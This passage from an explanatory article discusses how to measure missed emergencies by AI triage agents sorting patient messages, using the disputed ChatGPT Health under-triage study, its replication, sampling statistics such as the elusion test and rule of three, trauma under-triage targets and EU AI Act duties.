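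A service can still use ratings to judge whether replies are clear and polite, but it should take its urgency labels from clinicians who know how each case turned out, and keep the ratings out of any training that affects escalation. Support desks have the same problem with customer satisfaction scores. The customer with the browning plug would probably give five stars to an agent that sent the invoice within a minute, even if it never mentioned the heater.

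## How to measure missed urgent messages

A service has to count its missed emergencies to tell whether better training, a lower threshold or a new rule has reduced them. The best-known attempt to count an AI system's misses started a dispute about how much of the result came from the test rather than the software.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's consumer health service under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. When other researchers gave the same emergencies to six general models, under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on the wording of the case and the format of the answer.

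### Where the 51.6% comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests. They presented each of these 60 cases in 16 ways, varying the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. In January 2026, within days of the service's launch, they put all 960 versions to ChatGPT Health and made it choose one of four letters:

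- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

Three of the paper's authors, all physicians, set the correct level using published guidelines. They accepted two neighbouring levels for half the cases and a single level for the rest. On the single-level cases, ChatGPT Health was right 93.0% of the time at level B and 76.9% at level C, but only 35.2% at A and 48.4% at D.

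According to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the team's own institution, the service under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. But emergency care (level D) was the only correct level for just four of the 60 cases. Two described a worsening asthma attack, and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each case had 16 variants, for a total of 64 answers. Of these, 33 were too low, and 28 of those were for asthma.

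After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 variants of these cases. The miss rate therefore depends heavily on which emergencies a test includes.

| Emergencies counted | Under-triaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and ketoacidosis | 33 of 64 | 51.6% |
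| All six conditions | 33 of 192 | 17.2% |
| All except asthma | 5 of 160 | 3.1% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues had reasons to report the added cases separately: these were textbook emergencies, and the researchers tested them more than two weeks later, by which time OpenAI may have changed the model. Still, none of these rates estimates how many real emergencies the service misses, because nobody chose the conditions to match what patients ask about. The same problem affects the encouraging results from Yamin and colleagues, whose main analysis used the same 64 emergency prompts.

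When relatives and friends played symptoms down, the effect was also more mixed than summaries of the study suggest. In borderline cases, their remarks raised the share of answers that differed from the baseline from 3.3% to 13.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues say most of these shifts were toward less urgent care, but the split was 21 to 19. Only 3 of the 480 borderline answers fell below the lowest acceptable level. In the clear cases at levels C and D, under-triage was 13.4% with the remarks and 17.9% without them, a difference that chance could explain. The remarks made borderline advice less consistent, but the study provides little evidence that they made it unsafe.

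### The same cases in a different format

For *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, David Fraile Navarro and three colleagues gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the 60 cases, either in the original wording or in a patient-style rewrite with the same facts. They asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two language models then assigned a triage level to each written answer. These are the under-triage rates for the four emergency cases.

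| | Model chose a letter | Model answered in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient-style wording | 21% | 50% |

Every answer included in the 50% advised the patient to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, see a clinician today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The judging models scored this advice as C because the scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours".

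The replication shows that the headline rate isn't stable across answer formats for these six models. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region, so the replication doesn't show that it was safe. The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so some of the difference between formats may come from changed advice rather than scoring.

One failure recurred in every format. The models usually placed the asthma case without measurements below D, as ChatGPT Health had done in 15 of 16 variants. The clinician who audited the replication's scoring didn't think D was the only defensible answer for that case. Much of the 51.6% figure therefore reflects a disagreement about how quickly one asthma patient needed care.

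Fraile Navarro and colleagues also changed their conclusions. In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, they used newly written scenarios and blamed format instead of capability. After testing the original cases, they dropped the general claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage and narrowed the title.

Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly to the replication, but they had answered similar objections from a reviewer before publication. They said that requiring the models to choose a letter made the scoring reproducible, and acknowledged that they hadn't tested other prompt wordings. They also argued that 51.6% was probably a lower bound, since real patients describe their symptoms less clearly. The replication gives this argument little support, because patient-style wording added only two misses in 48 answers when the models had to choose a letter.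 But the patient-style versions kept every fact, and real patients may leave some out.

OpenAI also objected. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of performance in real use, and Medical Economics reported the company's argument that patients can answer follow-up questions. This is a fair point about a chatbot, but it matters less for an agent that sorts a clinic's inbox. That agent often has to choose a label based on a single message, so forcing the model to answer with a letter is the more realistic test.

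A clinic should therefore test the agent in the output format it will use. In a follow-up with three small open models, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, 2026) found that asking for a single letter instead of prose lowered accuracy in one model and seemed to raise it in the other two. In both formats, the researchers could use the models' internal activity to detect whether a case was an emergency about equally well. The differences appeared mainly when the model selected its answer.

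### Why a live inbox hides its misses

Test cases are already labeled as urgent or not, but in a live inbox, nobody knows that an unflagged message was urgent until someone reads it or the patient comes to harm. Setting A in the running example leaves 8,957 messages unflagged each day, two of them urgent. If a nurse reads 1,000 of the unflagged messages at random, each urgent one has about an 11% chance of being in the sample. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.888², or about 21%. For a 95% chance, the nurse would have to read almost 7,000.

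Checking only the messages that the agent flags distorts measurement as well as training. This is verification bias, which arises when a test's result determines which cases get checked. Under setting B, nurses confirm that 45 of the messages flagged each day are urgent. If only one of the day's five misses is discovered, perhaps through a complaint, the agent will appear to have caught 45 of 46 urgent messages (98%), when it actually caught 45 of 50 (90%).

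Begg and Greenes described a standard correction for this bias in 1983. A service can apply it by checking a random share of the unflagged messages and scaling up what it finds. Suppose nurses read one in ten unflagged messages for 20 days under setting B. They would expect to find about 10 of the 100 misses, and multiplying by ten gives the correct total of 100. With 900 urgent messages caught, the estimated sensitivity is 90%. By chance, they could easily find as few as 5 misses or as many as 16, which would put the estimate between 85% and 95%. At 36 seconds a message, this would take about 195 hours.

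If nurses save time by reading a larger share of the messages just below the threshold, they have to weight the emergencies they find. Suppose they read 250 of the 1,000 messages nearest the threshold and 250 of the other 7,957. Each emergency found in the first group counts as 4 misses, because they read one in 4 of those messages, and each one found in the second group counts as about 32.

It would be a mistake to read only the first group, because confident misses like the water-tablet message score far below the threshold.

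Reviewers find serious misses much faster by tracing back from later emergency visits, unplanned admissions and deaths than by reading messages at random. A reviewer who knows that the patient had a stroke will probably see warnings in any message, so the clinic should hide the outcomes from reviewers and mix in messages from patients who stayed well.

These traced cases can't give a miss rate by themselves. Some patients whose messages were missed recover by luck or go to a hospital that doesn't share its records, so the list leaves them out. Others avoid the emergency department because the agent caught their message and a nurse treated them early, so the list can overrepresent misses. Support desks could trace back from refunds for fires or hacked accounts, but their lists would have similar gaps.

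### The elusion test

Lawyers have a related problem when they use software to search millions of documents for evidence. They read a random sample of the documents the software set aside as irrelevant and calculate the share that are relevant, which they call the elusion rate.

If reviewers find nothing, the sample size determines what they can conclude. Suppose the true rate is r. The chance of finding no misses in n messages is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small r gives:

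**r ≈ 3 / n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After reading 3,000 unflagged messages without finding an emergency, a clinic can be 95% confident that the elusion rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, about nine of the 8,957 unflagged messages each day would still be emergencies. The table assumes that the agent catches 48 emergencies a day, as under setting A, and that nurses draw the sample over several weeks.

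| Unflagged messages read, none urgent | Misses a day could be as high as | Sensitivity could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 | 64% |
| 3,000 | 9 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 95% |

Even an agent that performs as well as setting A would produce the last result only about one time in ten, because 10,000 unflagged messages would contain two emergencies on average.

A low elusion rate is also not very informative when urgent messages are rare. An agent that escalated nothing would have an elusion rate of only 0.5% in this inbox. A service should convert the rate into a count of missed urgent messages and compare that count with the number caught.

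### How many known emergencies a test needs

Testing an agent on emergencies that clinicians have already confirmed takes far fewer messages. By the rule of three, if the agent misses none of 60 urgent messages, its miss rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence.

A test that allows no misses can fail a good agent. An agent with a true miss rate of 1% would pass the 60-message test only 55% of the time. A larger test can allow some misses and still show, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below 5%.

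| Misses allowed | Urgent messages needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 5 | 208 |

The same 1% agent would pass the 208-message test about 98% of the time.

These calculations treat each message as a separate emergency. On that basis, ChatGPT Health's perfect score on 128 textbook variants puts its miss rate below 2.3%, but the variants covered only four conditions. If we treat those four as a random sample of textbook emergencies, the service could still fail on up to 53% of such conditions. One of the study's reviewers similarly pointed out that the main test's 960 prompts add little information if changing the patient's details hardly affects the answers.

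### A test plan for an inbox agent

A clinic could start with about 200 different emergencies that cover all six ways of burying urgency. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model for choosing cases, because its 50 cases include high-risk patients, borderline ones, and atypical ones with misleading cues. The people who write the prompt or train the model shouldn't see the test messages, because they could tune the agent to those messages without improving it on others.

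Each emergency should have a plain version and a casual one with the same facts, as in the rewriting experiments. Here is an invented result for 200 pairs.

| | Casual version caught | Casual version missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version caught | 176 | 15 |
| Plain version missed | 3 | 6 |

The agent missed 10.5% of the casual versions and 4.5% of the plain ones. The evidence that wording matters comes from the 18 pairs in which the agent missed only one version. It missed the casual version in 15 of those pairs and the plain version in 3. If wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time.

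The clinic should report both miss rates as well as the gap, since an agent that missed half the urgent messages in each style would have no gap. The clinic also needs harmless messages in both styles to measure false alarms.

A clinician should check every pair before the test. In the replication of the ChatGPT Health study, a physician reviewed the 60 patient-style rewrites and rejected eight because they had changed the urgency or the content, in some cases only by softening an urgent cue.

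Other pairs of messages can test one kind of burying at a time. Srirag and colleagues separated the effect of a complaint's content from the effect of its position, and a clinic could do the same by moving an unchanged sentence about breathlessness from the start of a message to the end. It could also add harmless facts. In one suicidal-thoughts case, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. Normal results don't always suppress the banner, since another case showed the opposite tendency, but the banner's appearance clearly depended on more than the danger.

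If the agent also talks to the writer, the test should continue after its first decision. Mittal and colleagues argue that an agent still fails if it resists minimisation in one turn but gives in to another form of it later. The clinic should record the lowest urgency the agent assigns after the danger appears, ignoring any decrease justified by a new fact.

#### Weighing the misses

Counting every miss equally can make the more dangerous agent score better. If clinicians judge a missed stroke to be as bad as 500 false alarms and a missed urinary infection as bad as 20, then one missed stroke is as bad as 25 missed urinary infections.

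| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary infections missed | 6 | 1 |
| Strokes missed | 0 | 1 |
| Total misses | 6 | 2 |
| Total harm, in false alarms | 120 | 520 |

Agent Y misses fewer emergencies but does more than four times as much harm. The clinic should choose the weights before it sees the results, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a product.

How far the agent underrates an emergency also matters. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) numbers the four urgency levels and subtracts the correct level from the chosen one. A negative average means the chatbot tends to rate urgency too low. On its own, this average would be misleading, because one emergency placed two levels too low cancels out two minor cases each placed one level too high. The study avoids this by using missed emergencies as its main result and also reporting the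 average size of the errors.

All 23 missed emergencies in that study came with a "high" confidence rating, as did 95.6% of all answers that included a rating. A clinic that plans to pass messages the agent is unsure about to a person should check whether the agent's confidence is lower when it misses an emergency.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports severe misses on 50 high-risk respiratory cases separately for newer models.

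| Model | Under-triaged | Severely under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11 | 5 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but there are too few severe misses to distinguish the models reliably. The overall rates are also uncertain. ChatGPT-5.5 missed 4 of 50 cases, so its true miss rate on such cases could be from about 2% to 19%.

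A finer scale would help with cases like the disputed asthma one. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, used ten possible actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. Harada also made the model's answers more repeatable, but the model still under-triaged urgent cases.

#### Results by group

The agent's average miss rate can be acceptable even if its rate is high for people who write in a dialect, have a psychiatric history or use a translated form. If 30 of 300 test emergencies come from one such group, the agent could catch all 30 and still have a true miss rate of up to about 10% for that group. To lower that limit to 5%, the clinic needs about 60 emergencies from each group, and the agent must catch all of them.

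A small test that finds "no significant difference" is weak evidence of equal treatment. In the clear cases at levels C and D, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of the variants that described the patient as Black and 14.3% of those that didn't mention race. The uncertainty range for this comparison ran from half the odds of under-triage to more than seven times the odds. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged to reviewers that the result doesn't rule out a harmful difference.

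#### When clinicians disagree

The three physicians who labelled the ChatGPT Health cases agreed almost perfectly, but they all worked from the same guidelines. An outside clinician then disputed the asthma label. In the replication's audit, the same clinician re-examined 15 contested answers and chose a level within the original study's accepted range for only six.

A test should keep every clinician's label, not just the final one. The clinic can then report misses separately for messages that all the clinicians called urgent and those that only a majority did. It can also measure how often each clinician misses an emergency that the others recognise, which gives the agent a human standard to meet.

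Opinions can be checked against outcomes, as in the UT Southwestern comparisons that Alexander describes. This avoids arguments between clinicians, but hindsight can make a sensible precaution look like a mistake.

#### Time until a person acts

Flagging a message counts as a catch, but the patient benefits only when someone responds, so the clinic should measure the time from the writer's first message to the first action that could help, such as a phone call. That time should include any follow-up questions from the agent and the wait for answers.

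Suppose setting B flags 45 urgent messages and misses five, and staff act on each flagged message after 10 minutes and each missed one after 14.4 hours. The median wait is 10 minutes, which is unaffected by the five long delays. The mean is about 95 minutes, though no patient waited close to that long. A report would be clearer if it stated that 90% of urgent patients got help within an hour and listed the longest delays.

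This measurement must include the urgent messages that the agent didn't flag, because otherwise an agent could improve its average by flagging only obvious emergencies. The clinic can estimate these missed messages from its random sample and traced cases.

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji calls real-world triage performance the "litmus test" for patient-facing tools of this kind. Before launch, a clinic can partly test this by running the agent silently while staff handle every message as usual and label its urgency. If one message in 200 is urgent, the clinic would need about 12,000 messages to collect 60 urgent ones. After launch, the clinic should repeat the fixed test whenever the vendor changes the model or anyone edits the prompt.

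### The trauma surgeons' 5% target

The American College of Surgeons, which sets standards for US trauma centres, has long advised keeping under-triage at or below 5% and has accepted over-triage of roughly 25% to 35% to achieve that.

A clinic that borrows the target has to decide what the 5% is a percentage of. One method divides the number of severely injured patients who didn't go to a trauma centre by the number of all severely injured patients. But many hospitals use a table called the Cribari matrix to calculate an elusion rate, which is the number of severely injured patients who didn't get the full trauma team divided by the number of all patients who didn't get it.

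| Measure | Setting A | Setting B | Escalate nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses as a share of urgent messages | 4% | 10% | 100% |
| Misses as a share of unflagged messages | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| False alarms as a share of flagged messages | 95% | 82% | No flags |

Setting A meets the 5% target by the first measure, and B doesn't. Even an agent that never escalates anything easily meets the target by the second measure. The second measure is more informative in a trauma centre, where severe injuries are much more common than emergencies in this inbox.

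In the matrix, over-triage is the share of full-team responses that went to patients without severe injuries. Both settings are far above 35% on that measure, though having a nurse open a message takes much less staff time than gathering a surgical team around a bed.

Missing no more than 5% of urgent messages is a reasonable starting target. But in an inbox with 50 emergencies a day, it allows about 900 misses a year. A service that considers a miss as bad as 500 false alarms may want a lower target.

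### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act classes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, along with software that classifies emergency calls or decides which get help first. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep event logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and delayed this category's start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same new date. Triage software can also be high-risk as part of a regulated medical device, and the rules for such products start later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

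The Act's triage category clearly covers software that prioritises patients in an emergency department. An agent that sorts a family doctor's inbox is a harder case, because most of the messages aren't emergencies. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk to health, and its introduction lists sorting incoming documents into categories as one such task. A vendor might rely on that example, but if the agent labelled a message as a refill request and this delayed treatment for heart failure, that would be a strong argument against the exemption. The triage category doesn't cover a shop's support desk.

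The Act sets no maximum miss rate, but providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. A system can have high overall accuracy and still miss emergencies, so a buyer should ask for its sensitivity on urgent messages and the number of emergencies in the test. Organizations that use high-risk systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which would give a clinic time to trace many hospital admissions back to messages the agent had filed as routine.
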